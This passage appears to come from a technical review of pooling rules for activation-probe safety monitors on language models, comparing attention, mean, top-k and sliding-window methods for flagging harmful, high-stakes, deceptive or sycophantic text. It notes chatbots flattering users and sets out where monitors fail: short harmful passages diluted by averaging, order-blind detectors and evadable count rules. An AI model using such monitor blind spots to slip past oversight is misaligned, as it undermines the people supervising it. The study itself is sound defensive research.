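The formula is the 2018 one with tokens as spans and no hidden layer. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines whether it counts for or against the label. As with plain averaging, scoring the tokens before or after pooling gives the same result. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the study, q and v have 8,192 entries each. By the paper's estimate, running the probe takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a second copy of the model on the text takes about 140 billion.

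*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula outside harm detection, applying it to a model's reasoning to predict whether the model's forecast is correct.

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. This category is broader than harmful content and includes, for example, an anxious question about a medical emergency. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages, each with a single label. GPT-4o wrote the messages to describe matching high-stakes and low-stakes situations. The test sets contained 6,461 other texts, including chatbot conversations, medical reports, social media posts and sessions in which a model used software tools.

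They compared six pooling rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token, the maximum of rolling means, attention, and a "softmax" rule. The softmax rule weights each token by its own score, as auto-pool does, but with a fixed setting instead of a learned one. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small gaps between them. Attention led on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. The attention probe's AUC averaged 0.916 over the six test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes texts, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier.

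McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the three leading rules did well because they use every token, and the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its context. The two rules based on a maximum came close only on a set of conversations between doctors and patients, where specific words may reveal the stakes. Judging the stakes of a conversation differs from finding one malicious command in an otherwise harmless session, so the results are little evidence of how well attention would do on that task. The test sets were also easier than real traffic in one respect, because the researchers discarded texts whose stakes GPT-4o rated from 4 to 7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

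Mean pooling did best with few training examples, and attention and softmax overtook it only once there was enough data. Ilse and colleagues had found the reverse with digits, probably because their network had to learn to recognise a 9 from the bag labels, and attention directed that learning to the right images. A probe starts with features that are already learned, so the attention vector q adds parameters to fit. A developer with only a few dozen labelled conversations may do better with the mean.

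All of these texts were short. The average length ranged from 23 tokens in a set of adversarial prompts to 804 in the tool-use sessions, and no text exceeded 4,000 tokens. The synthetic training messages probably averaged about 100 tokens, as a held-out sample did.

### Comparisons on short exchanges in 2026

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, report a clearer advantage for learned pooling. They trained probes to detect toxic prompts from the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are toxic with the share of toxic prompts that are flagged. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, fixed pooling (the mean or the maximum, whichever did better on validation data) scored 73.5, a simple attention rule scored 80.5, and a larger design with multi-head self-attention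 scored 84.5. On the broader WildGuardMix data, the three methods scored 82.8, 86.0 and 88.6.

The advantage was larger when the probes were tested on unfamiliar data. After training on WildGuardMix, fixed pooling scored 53.3 on ToxicChat, the simple attention rule 64.8 and multi-head self-attention 72.9. The advantage also varied between models. On a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, the simple rule beat fixed pooling on ToxicChat by only about two points.

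These gains can't all come from picking out the right tokens, because the probes pool twice. They first combine the tokens within each layer of the language model and then the layers, using the same kind of rule both times. Much of the simple rule's lead may come from choosing good layers. The rule's attention score is tanh(w · x), which always lies between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a 500-token prompt, one token can therefore receive at most about 1.5% of the weight. In the design of Ilse and colleagues, tanh comes before the multiplication by w, so training can make the differences between scores much larger.

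The multi-head design updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens, then takes an ordinary mean or maximum. It has about 35 million trainable parameters, compared with 100,000 for the simple rule and 3,000 for fixed pooling. Its higher scores are evidence that a more powerful probe helps, but only indirect evidence that learned weights do. Meyoyan and Del Corro limited their speed tests to 512 tokens and list full documents and multi-turn conversations among the cases that may run into memory problems.

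Two other studies compared pooling rules on a single layer, which makes the effect of the rule easier to isolate. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for high stakes, deception and *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe replies and tested them on a 32-billion-parameter model's replies to jailbreak attacks.

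| Test set | Mean | Last token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.774 | 0.686 | 0.755 |
| Sycophantic answers to sums (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.861 |
| Lies told while playing a role (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.706 | 0.554 | 0.657 |
| Deceptive sales talk and similar scenarios (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.974 | 0.818 | 0.989 |
| Unsafe replies to jailbreaks (Guan and colleagues) | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.965 |

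*All figures are AUCs. The rows from Bajwa and Poesio compare probes based on logistic regression, on data unlike their training data.*

The best rule depends on where the evidence is. Evidence about the stakes of a conversation is spread over the whole text, so the mean does well and the last token does badly. In the sycophancy data, the evidence is concentrated. In one example, a professor states that Bishkek is in Germany, and the sycophantic and honest replies differ only in the country named at the end. Averaging dilutes that one word with the rest of the reply. In one example from this data, the attention probe put 0.38 of its weight on the word that repeated the user's mistake. A last-token probe that used the difference between the two classes' average activations did even better on the sums, with an AUC of 0.879, because the last token comes just after the answer.

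Attention ranked first or second in all four rows of Bajwa and Poesio's results. It is a sensible choice when a developer doesn't know where the evidence will be, although a fixed rule that happens to match the data can beat it. But on the high-stakes conversations, at a false positive rate of 1%, the attention probe caught only 7% of positive cases and the mean probe caught 5%.

Attention came last in the comparison by Guan and colleagues, but they trained the attention probe for only one pass over the data. They trained the mean and last-token probes for up to 200 passes and kept the best version of each. The gap of 0.017 between attention and the mean may reflect this difference in training rather than the pooling rule. A probe that took the maximum over 16-token rolling averages also had only one pass and scored 0.971.

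That rolling probe was the best of the four when Guan and colleagues ran them on replies as the model wrote them. It raised an alarm on 91% of harmful replies and 1.7% of safe ones, compared with 82% and 4.7% for attention and 91% and 8.1% for the mean. The mean typically raised its first alarm 29% of the way through a reply, compared with about 15% for attention and 14% for the rolling probe. A plain average changes slowly because every earlier token counts as much as the newest one, whereas attention can shift most of its weight to a harmful passage as soon as one appears.

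All of these comparisons used texts far shorter than a coding agent's transcript. Bajwa and Poesio's probes read a median of 58 tokens per training example for high stakes and six for deception. Their replies about sums had about 11 tokens, and the high-stakes test conversations averaged 276 by McKenzie and colleagues' count. Guan and colleagues capped their training texts at 1,536 tokens. In a text of six tokens, even mean pooling gives each token 17% of the weight, so differences between pooling rules that matter at 500,000 tokens can barely appear.

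### What the weights are supposed to show

Supporters of attention pooling also expect it to find the evidence. Ilse and colleagues argue that in a positive bag, the instances most likely to be positive should receive the highest weights. A doctor could then check the regions that led to a diagnosis, and a moderator the turns that led to an alarm. They show a bag of 13 digits in which the network highlighted every 9, and a colon image whose heat map closely matches the marked epithelial cells. The heat map from max pooling of instance scores picked out only a few of those cells.

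These pictures are selected examples and don't measure how often the weights are right. The weights also sum to one in every document, so some spans get the highest weights even in a harmless conversation. This isn't visible in the heat maps because Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights in each image to make the largest 1.

A large weight also doesn't show whether a span pushed the verdict toward harm or away from it. In an attention probe, a token's contribution is its weight a_t multiplied by its score v · x_t. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which "jammer" had the highest score for high stakes, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest weights, and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. A reviewer who saw only the weights would have looked at the reassuring words. Accurate verdicts on whole documents therefore can't establish that the weights locate harm, which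 has to be tested separately against labels for individual spans.

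## The view that several spans must agree

Max pooling and attention pooling can both flag a text because of a single span. But a high-scoring span may only contain an alarming word, and students, scientists and novelists use the same words as people who mean harm. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, published in April 2026, He, Sel and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, describe an existing probe that classified a request for help naming fictional diseases in a science-fiction novel as harmful, apparently because it contained the name "Neo-Ebola". The probe came from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose developers had also noticed that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate language-model classifiers did. Its training data already included many harmless texts on the same subjects, so He and colleagues attribute the errors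 partly to how the probe combines scores.

Requiring several alarms to agree can also reduce false positives. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check has a 40.1% chance of at least one over ten independent checks. If the operator acted only on two or more alarms, the chance would fall to 8.6%, and with three or more, to 1.2%. But checks on the same conversation are rarely independent. If a virologist's vocabulary sets off the first alarm, it will probably set off the others too.

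### From one witness to a minimum number

Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer (2003), in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, arranged the possible rules in a hierarchy. Let n_c be the number of spans of kind c in a document. Their *presence-based* rule requires at least one span of every kind on a list:

n_c ≥ 1 for every required kind c

For example, a platform might classify a message thread as a scam if it contains at least one promise of money and at least one request for bank details. If the rule required only one kind of span, it would be the standard assumption. In the key-chain version of the problem, the door has several different locks, and a useful chain needs a key for each.

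*GateWatch* (2026) describes a monitor that works in a similar way. It records whether each feature of a language model's activations occurs on any token, and looks up the resulting combination of yes-or-no answers in a table. In the spam message "Get your free prize", both "free" and "prize" count as offers, but the monitor records only that an offer is present, so the second offer has no effect.

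A *threshold-based* rule does take the number into account, with a separate minimum t_c for each kind:

n_c ≥ t_c for every required kind c

The platform might flag a conversation only if it contains one request for bank details and at least three messages that press for a quick reply. One urgent message is normal between friends, but three are more suspicious. In the lock example, the door has several copies of each lock, and a person needs enough keys to open them all at once.

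A *count-based* rule adds a maximum, u_c:

t_c ≤ n_c ≤ u_c for every kind c

The platform could set the maximum at zero for messages that refer to an existing order, because a shop has legitimate reasons to ask a customer about payment. This would reduce false alarms, but a scammer could escape detection by inventing an order number. Under the other rules in the hierarchy, an extra message can't clear a thread.

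Each rule includes the one before it as a special case. Setting every minimum to one turns a threshold-based rule into a presence-based one, and a maximum that no document could reach has no effect. But in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, Foulds and Frank (2010) note that the hierarchy leaves out some simple rules. It can't express "any two of these five warning signs", because its rules require every kind on the list. Foulds and Frank trace this type of rule to separate work by Scott and colleagues.

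A threshold-based rule also makes training harder, because a learner can't just search for spans that never occur in harmless documents. A harmless thread may contain two urgent messages of the kind that makes another thread a scam. Weidmann and colleagues therefore considered methods built on the standard assumption "doomed to fail" on such problems.

Their own method first trains a decision tree on all instances, giving each the label of its bag. It then counts how many of a bag's instances reach each node of the tree, and a second classifier learns to predict the bag's label from these counts. They tested the method on artificial data in which a bag was positive only if it contained two kinds of instance. With an extra step that kept the tree from splitting on irrelevant features, it classified 94% to 100% of bags correctly, compared with 79% to 84% for a support vector machine. The artificial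 data followed the assumed rule exactly, so these results are no evidence that harmful documents follow it.

### Training on sliding windows

The probe that He and colleagues set out to improve is SWiM, from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its developers had one label for each exchange between a user and a model, but they wanted to be able to stop a reply partway through, so they needed a score at every token. The probe computes a logit z_t for each token and averages the latest 16:

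z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

The simplest way to train it would be to compare every window's score with the label of the exchange. But a harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same harmless words. Those words would then have both labels, and training would push their probability of harm towards 50%. SWiM avoids this by giving high-scoring windows more weight in the loss:

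L = Σ w_t · loss(Y, z̄_t)

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here loss(Y, z̄_t) is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and the temperature τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. The weights multiply each window's loss, not its score.

Suppose an exchange has 100 windows that score −4 and ten that score 4. If its label is "harmful", the unweighted average loss is 3.65, almost all of it from the low-scoring windows. The weighted loss is only 0.03, so training does little to raise the scores of the harmless parts of the exchange. If the label is "harmless", the unweighted loss is 0.38 and the weighted loss is 4.00, so training concentrates on the ten windows that would have caused a false alarm.

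The developers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded most often when the probe used neither smoothing nor the weighted loss, less often when it used one of them, and least often when it used both.

He and colleagues object that a few high-scoring windows can still satisfy this loss. In the example above, the ten high-scoring windows could cover as few as 25 tokens. If those tokens include a word that is common in harmful exchanges, the probe can learn to recognise the word instead of the request.

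### Averaging the eight highest windows

Their alternative, SC-TopK, keeps the 16-token windows but averages the K highest window scores before computing the loss. With their usual setting of K = 8, the score of the exchange is

z = (z̄₍₁₎ + z̄₍₂₎ + … + z̄₍₈₎) / 8

where z̄₍₁₎ is the highest window score, z̄₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. A harmful exchange has a low loss only if this average is high, and a harmless exchange only if its eight most suspicious windows have a low average.

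This average is similar to a threshold-based rule that requires at least eight spans of one kind, but it isn't a strict count. If the highest-scoring window scores 12 and the next seven score −1 each, the average is 0.625, which is on the harmful side of zero. A strict count would classify the exchange as harmless because the eighth-highest score is −1. SC-TopK uses this average only in training. When the probe monitors a conversation, it tracks an exponential moving average that gives the newest score a weight of 10%, so it doesn't count windows when deciding whether to raise an alarm.

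He and colleagues add a penalty for uneven scores. It gives each window a weight p_t between 0 and 1, which is larger for higher scores, and computes a weighted variance:

p_t = sigm(z̄_t / 2)

μ = Σ p_t·z̄_t / Σ p_t

penalty = Σ p_t·(z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

They multiply the penalty by 0.01 and add it to the loss, but only for harmless exchanges. In the exchange with 100 windows at −4 and ten at 4, the penalty is 15.6 and adds 0.16 to the loss. If all the windows scored −4, it would add nothing. They exempt harmful exchanges because a harmful request and the later messages that develop it can be far apart, with harmless text in between.

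The penalty's stated purpose is to make neighbouring tokens agree, but the formula does not depend on position, so shuffling the windows would give the same result. It discourages isolated spikes in harmless exchanges, but it would discourage a single long run of high scores in much the same way.

### Short harmful passages

A harmful sentence may be too short to fill eight windows. For example, the highest-scoring window in a conversation might score 4 and the next seven −1, with an alarm threshold of 0.

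| Number of windows averaged (K) | Result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 8 | −0.375 | No |

With K = 8, the average hides the harmful window. If the conversation is labeled "harmful", training also raises all eight scores, even though seven of the windows may be harmless.

One reply is to choose a smaller K. With K = 4, the detector flags the conversation above, but it also flags a student's question that gets the same scores because of one alarming word. He et al. compared values of 4, 8 and 16 and got the best results with 8. They suggest that 16 brought too many irrelevant windows into the average. The best value for another detector will depend on the length of the harmful passages it is meant to catch.

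The other reply is that the windows overlap. They advance one token at a time, so eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, about the length of a sentence. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, which makes one high score beside seven low ones unlikely. For example, suppose harmful tokens score 6 and all others score −4:

| Length of harmful passage | Highest window | Average of eight highest |
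|---|---|---|
| 23 tokens | 6 | 6 |
| 16 tokens | 6 | 4.75 |
| 10 tokens | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| 5 tokens | −0.875 | −0.875 |

The detector misses the five-token passage because averaging within each window dilutes it too much. K doesn't cause the miss, since twelve different windows contain the whole passage and the eight highest therefore have the same score.

Overlapping windows resolve the objection, but they also weaken the argument for the method. A single token with an extreme score normally appears in 16 windows and raises them all equally, so eight high-scoring windows are not eight separate pieces of evidence. Eight windows without overlap would be closer to separate evidence, but they would cover 128 tokens, which is more than a short harmful sentence contains. If SC-TopK makes a probe less sensitive to keywords, it is probably because its loss changes how the probe learns to score tokens.

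### Results in biology and chemistry

He and colleagues trained probes on three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They used two test sets for biology. One combined 7,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards with 11,000 harmless conversations from ordinary chatbot users. The other was an in-house collection in which both the harmful and the harmless conversations were about biology. For chemistry, they trained on synthetic requests and tested on 895 harmful requests and 3,127 harmless texts, including exam questions and real chemistry conversations.

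Their main measure is a version of the AUC that puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%, so it emphasises the low rates an operator can tolerate. The table shows the results for the Llama model, in percent.

| Training rule | Biology | Biology, with penalty | Chemistry | Chemistry, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max of rolling means attention | 56.5 | 57.4 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
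| SWiM | 65.4 | 69.0 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| Average of eight highest windows | 78.8 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

*The penalty applies to harmless exchanges only.*

In biology, most of the improvement over SWiM comes from averaging the highest windows, and the penalty adds about three points. In chemistry, the differences are small, and the new method's results have a standard deviation of nearly three points. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well cancelled its benefit there.

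He and colleagues also report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a false positive rate of 1%. This may mean percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report for their main measure is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15.

The in-house biology conversations are the best evidence for their view. On the first biology test set, where the harmless examples were ordinary chats, the max of rolling means attention probe that He and colleagues took from Kramár and colleagues scored 93.4% and SC-TopK scored 96.0%. When the harmless conversations were also about biology, the attention probe fell to 19.6% and SC-TopK to 68.3%. A detector that relies on subject matter would do badly on this second test. The chemistry results also support their view, though less strongly. On all three models, SC-TopK improved on SWiM by more when the harmless texts were chemistry conversations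 (4.1 to 8.2 points) than when they were conversations on other subjects (0.5 to 6.4 points).

The benefit was smaller in a direct test of false alarms caused by keywords. He et al. paired 64 alarming biological terms with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typing errors. A language model wrote a prompt for each pair, and another removed any that looked at all suspicious, leaving 448. Every probe did worse on this set than on the ordinary tests. SC-TopK beat SWiM by 1.5 points of AUC on the Llama model and 2.7 on the Qwen model, but another probe beat SC-TopK on both. A fine-tuned language-model classifier also did worse on this set, so the way a probe combines its scores can't be the only cause of these errors.

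The advantage disappeared on the short texts that McKenzie and colleagues used to test for high-stakes conversations. These averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biology and chemistry exchanges. Averaged over the six test sets, the Llama results were 69.7% for attention, 67.7% for softmax, 67.1% for the mean, 66.5% for SC-TopK and 65.9% for SWiM. He and colleagues attribute this to the shorter texts and the looser definition of "high-stakes". SC-TopK also has little to select from in very short texts. Prompts in the shortest set average 23 tokens, and a text of that length has eight full windows, so SC-TopK averages them all.

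SC-TopK also failed on conversations full of alarming terms. Like most of the probes, it flagged players who asked for advice on a game about spreading a disease. He and colleagues report a similar problem in long professional discussions, where technical language produces high scores throughout. Requiring several spans to agree helps when the alarming words are isolated, as in the novelist's request, but an expert may use them in every paragraph.

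Alfano and colleagues tried to make each score more reliable instead. They used SWiM's weighted loss within labelled chunks, so a harmless chunk in a harmful transcript still counted as harmless in training. Their probe carries a memory of the earlier conversation from token to token, so a single high score can reflect more than one word. It raises an alarm at the first token that scores above the threshold. This approach needs labels for chunks, whereas SC-TopK needs only one label per exchange.

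### A guardrail that asks for a "sufficient number"

*Safe responses matter* describes OutGuard, a guardrail for models that accept images as well as text. It defines an output as harmful when a "sufficient number of instances" carry harmful signals, with tokens as the instances. The guardrail combines the tokens through the gated attention of Ilse and colleagues, which sets no minimum number of harmful tokens, although the definition seems to imply one.

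Suppose one token in an output of 100 is harmful and has an attention score of 6, while the others score 0. The harmful token gets about 80% of the total weight. Ten such tokens would together get about 98%. The increase is small because the weights always sum to one. Attention pooling can learn some rules that require several kinds of instance, but it passed only one of Raff and Holt's two tests of the threshold assumption.

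OutGuard's training also moves it further from counting harmful tokens. It penalizes the entropy of the weights, −Σ a_k log a_k, which is zero when one token has all the weight and about 2.08 when eight tokens share it equally. This encourages the guardrail to rely on fewer tokens. Another loss term makes the tokens with the largest weights resemble one another, but it doesn't require any particular number of them to be harmful.

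OutGuard requires agreement between layers of the language model. It trains a separate classifier on each layer, keeps those that do well on validation data, and decides by majority vote. For the LLaVA model, it kept 18 layers. But all the classifiers process the same tokens, so one alarming word could mislead most of them.

OutGuard still refuses many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On its main test set, it refused 7.5% of safe prompts with LLaVA and 6.3% with a Qwen model. On XSTest, a collection of prompts that seem harmful but are not, it refused 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen. The other guardrails in the comparison refused at least 71% with LLaVA and 78% with Qwen.

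## The view that a transcript must be read as a whole

On the fourth view, a transcript can be harmful even when no span in it is, in which case there is no witness to find. This view drops the premise, shared by the standard and threshold assumptions, that every span has a label and that these labels determine the document's label. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) extends the theory to functions other than the maximum but keeps that premise.

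*Conf-Guard* (2026) notes that most classifiers work on single turns and can't use the earlier conversation. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) recorded about 2 million chat messages in four games to see what gets past the filter of a platform with many underage users. The filter blocked isolated explicit terms but missed unsafe content that emerged over a conversation, including grooming. Because the same message can be innocent or part of grooming depending on the messages around it, the researchers split the chat into 38,856 blocks of about 50 messages. A language model flagged 7,254 blocks, and the researchers reviewed flagged messages by hand until no new categories appeared. The study shows that such harm gets through, but not how often, and it did not test whether a better message-by-message classifier would have caught it.

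### Three transcripts that defeat a bag of labelled turns

Suppose a user asks a gym's chatbot when Anna's Tuesday class ends, which exit she uses, and whether the lights in the car park work. Each question is ordinary, but together they suggest that the user plans to follow her. Now suppose Anna's husband, who is picking her up, asks only the first two questions, and another member asks only about the lights. Those two conversations are harmless, so under the standard assumption all three questions are harmless too. The first conversation would then also have to be harmless, so no labelling of the three questions gets all three conversations right.

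In the second example, one person sends three invitations to coffee and another writes "Please don't contact me again". The same four messages show a refusal if the invitations come first, but show someone ignoring the request three times if the request comes first. Order matters for coding agents too. An agent that asks permission to delete a folder, receives it and then deletes the folder has behaved well, while one that deletes the folder and then asks has not.

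The third example is the sentence "You're worthless and everyone knows it", which is abuse when one pupil sends it to another, but not when the recipient quotes it in a complaint, a novelist gives it to a villain, or a chatbot repeats it while declining to write such messages. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) calls this the difference between using words and mentioning them. It cites earlier work that recognised mentions of toxic phrases as a class of false alarms, such as a comment reporting that its author had deleted an insulting comment. Whether harmless context should lower a score is a separate dispute, but a detector can't implement either position without reading the context.

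Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of harm that builds up over turns. Let Y be the label of the conversation, g(t_i) a risk score for turn i read alone, and G(t_i) a score for the same turn that also takes the earlier turns into account. The conversation qualifies if

Y = 1, max g(t_i) < τ, and max G(t_i) ≥ θ

where τ and θ are the alarm thresholds. The definition is relative to the scorer. A conversation can stop qualifying when someone installs a better turn classifier or lowers τ. The third condition also excludes very little as it stands, because a function G that returned 1 for every turn would satisfy it. It has force only if G must also stay below θ on harmless conversations.

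### What independent scoring loses

A detector that scores each turn alone and then combines the scores by maximum, mean, top-k average or noisy-or gives the same result for every order of the turns. On a set of transcripts where harmful and harmless cases differ only in order, such a detector has an AUC of exactly 0.5, and more training data can't improve it.

Attention pooling has the same limit because it also treats the spans as unordered. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* that passing information between the spans first, as a transformer does through self-attention, does not remove this limit unless the network also receives the spans' positions.

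Even supplying positions may not be enough. Suppose a developer adds a vector e_k to whichever span stands at position k and then takes the mean. If π is any reordering of the K spans,

(1/K) · Σ (h_π(k) + e_k) = (1/K) · Σ h_k + (1/K) · Σ e_k

The right-hand side doesn't contain π, so the result is the same for every order. For order to affect the result, position has to interact with content before pooling, for example in another layer of the network.

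In the first example, an order-blind network that merges representations can learn that the three questions about Anna are dangerous in combination, much as Weidmann and colleagues' presence-based rule requires one span of each kind. In the second, it can't distinguish the two versions of the coffee invitations. In the third, it can detect that a document contains both an insult and the words "he wrote to me", but not whether those words introduce the insult or another sentence.

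### Ways of putting context back

The simplest remedy is to score longer, overlapping windows instead of single turns. If each window holds 20 turns and the next one starts 10 turns later, any two turns up to 10 places apart share at least one window, and the scorer reads them in order. Without overlap, even neighbouring turns can end up in different windows. With it, the scorer reads almost every turn twice, and distant turns, such as a request to stop at turn 12 and an invitation at turn 300, still share no window.

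A carried-forward summary can connect turns at any distance. The detector keeps a record m_t of the conversation so far and updates it at each turn:

s_t = f(x_t, m_{t−1}), m_t = u(m_{t−1}, x_t)

Here f scores the new turn x_t using the record, and u updates the record. The probe of Alfano and colleagues learns what to keep in its record. Mishra and colleagues instead specify three signals to track: how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer. A weighted average of these signals, with no training on labels, had an AUC of only about 0.60 on their own test conversations. A record is useful only if it keeps the facts that matter later, and the designer has to guess in advance which facts those are or learn them from data.

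Activation probes get some context automatically, because a token's activations reflect the text before it. The words of an invitation have different activations when they follow "Please don't contact me again", so even max pooling over token scores can distinguish an invitation sent after that request from one sent before it. But a token's activations don't reflect later text. If a message quotes an insult and then explains that it is evidence for a complaint, the insult's token scores can't reflect the explanation. A detector that runs the language model on each chunk separately also loses the context from earlier chunks.

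These remedies narrow the dispute with the first view. If instance k is the whole transcript up to turn k, instead of turn k alone, then the last instance is the full transcript, and at least one instance contains whatever makes the transcript harmful. The standard assumption then holds unless an early part looks harmful and later text shows that it wasn't. The remaining dispute is over how much text the scorer should read before pooling.

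*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour such as flattery, takes this middle course. The tested model receives the real conversation up to each user message and writes a reply, and a judge model checks every reply. A conversation violates a check if at least one reply does. All 15 models tested on both conversations and opening queries violated at least one check in a larger share of the conversations. For Grok-4.7, the share was 39% of conversations and 32% of opening queries. Part of the increase comes from conversations having more replies, each of which is another chance to fail. A higher rate of harm in longer conversations therefore does not prove that the harm lies in the combination of turns.

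### Whether single turns have labels at all

Human annotators have trouble labelling turns, which gives the fourth view some support. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) studied Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. Annotators saw the ten messages before each one they labelled, because many could not be classified without that context. Two annotators gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but harassment was so rare that chance would have produced about 96.8% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.112.

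Agreement on whether a conversation contains risk can be much better than agreement on where the risk starts. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a safety system and clinical annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a mental-health conversation contained risk. But where at least two annotators concurred, they placed the start of the risk at the same turn in only 61.3% of conversations. Some errors in locating harm may therefore occur because even people can't consistently identify where it starts.

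Warning signs also tend to come in groups. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) analysed 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations for factors that raise the risk of psychological harm. Other risk factors appeared alongside a given factor 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as expected from their overall frequencies, and a factor found in one reply tended to recur in the next. The paper treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of harm and the pattern over the conversation as a more useful signal. That position agrees with the threshold view about isolated alarms, but the results also confirm that alarms in one conversation are rarely independent.

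### Arrangement in tissue images

Pathologists face a similar problem with whole-slide images, which are very large tissue scans that software cuts into thousands of patches. Gleason grading of prostate cancer, for instance, depends on how cells form glands as well as which cells are present. Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish a slide's *composition*, meaning which kinds of patches it contains and how many, from their arrangement. They call a classifier spatially blind if arrangement matters to its task but scrambling the patches hardly changes its output.

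Their controlled experiment used bags of 50 handwritten digits, each with a position on a plane. In the first task, a bag was positive if it contained a 9, and positions were random. In the second, every bag contained one each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 along with 45 even digits. The five odd digits lay close together in positive bags and were scattered in negative ones. The table gives the AUCs.

| Method | Does the bag contain a 9? | Are the odd digits close together? |
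|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.998 | 0.505 |
| TransMIL, a transformer for patches | 0.995 | 0.532 |
| Histogram and graph network, trained together | 0.991 | 0.684 |
| The same two parts, trained in stages | 0.994 | 0.987 |

Attention pooling was certain to fail because it never receives the positions. The last two rows both describe one design, in which a histogram counts the kinds of digits and a graph network compares each digit with its nearest neighbours. When the researchers trained the two parts together, the parts learned little about arrangement. When they trained the histogram first, froze it, and then trained the graph network to correct its mistakes, the AUC rose to 0.987. The graph network had information about neighbours both times, but it learned to use that information only when the parts were trained in stages.

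Li and colleagues propose that composition is easier to learn and leaves too little error for the spatial part to learn from. Each update to the graph network is proportional to the current error, so its learning signal is ten times weaker when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 than when it gives 0.5. The digit task only partly supports this explanation, because composition does not predict the label in that task, so the histogram could reduce the error only by fitting chance patterns in the training bags.

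On real slides, arrangement mattered less. The full model had an AUC of 0.943 at grading prostate tissue, and the histogram alone had 0.903, about 91% of the full model's improvement over chance. Randomly reassigning all the patch positions lowered the full model's AUC to 0.905, close to the histogram's, but lowered those of two competing spatial models by only 0.007 and 0.015. Moving, rotating or rescaling the whole slide had no effect on the full model. Rewiring a quarter, half and all of the links between neighbouring patches reduced its AUC to 0.935, 0.924 and 0.907, so it does seem to use neighbourhoods. However, an attention-based correction with no access to positions reached 0.929, so much of the gain over the histogram came from better analysis of the patches themselves. The full model's improvement over the best competitor was statistically significant in four of nine tasks.

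The first version of the work, from May 2026, treated TransMIL's insensitivity to scrambled positions as evidence of spatial blindness. The November version cautions that scrambling may leave TransMIL's inputs unchanged, in which case this insensitivity is not evidence of what the model failed to learn.

### Synthetic bags with a known best answer

Real data can't show how far a method falls short of the best possible one, so *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2025) uses generated bags whose ideal classifier can be calculated. Each bag had 15 to 45 instances in a fixed order, and each instance had 768 features, only one of which was relevant. That feature's values were centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, except in three neighbouring instances of each positive bag, where they were centred on 2.

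A single high value is weak evidence here. In a negative bag of 30 instances, the chance that at least one relevant value exceeds 2 is about 50%. The chance that three neighbours average more than 2 is below 1%. If m_u is the average of the relevant feature over the three instances that start at position u, and K is the number of such runs, the ideal odds that the bag is positive work out to

[exp(6·m₁ − 6) + … + exp(6·m_K − 6)] / K

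This ranks bags exactly as log-sum-exp pooling with r = 6 does when applied to rolling means of three. For this kind of context, the ideal scoring method is a smoothed maximum much like those used in activation probes.

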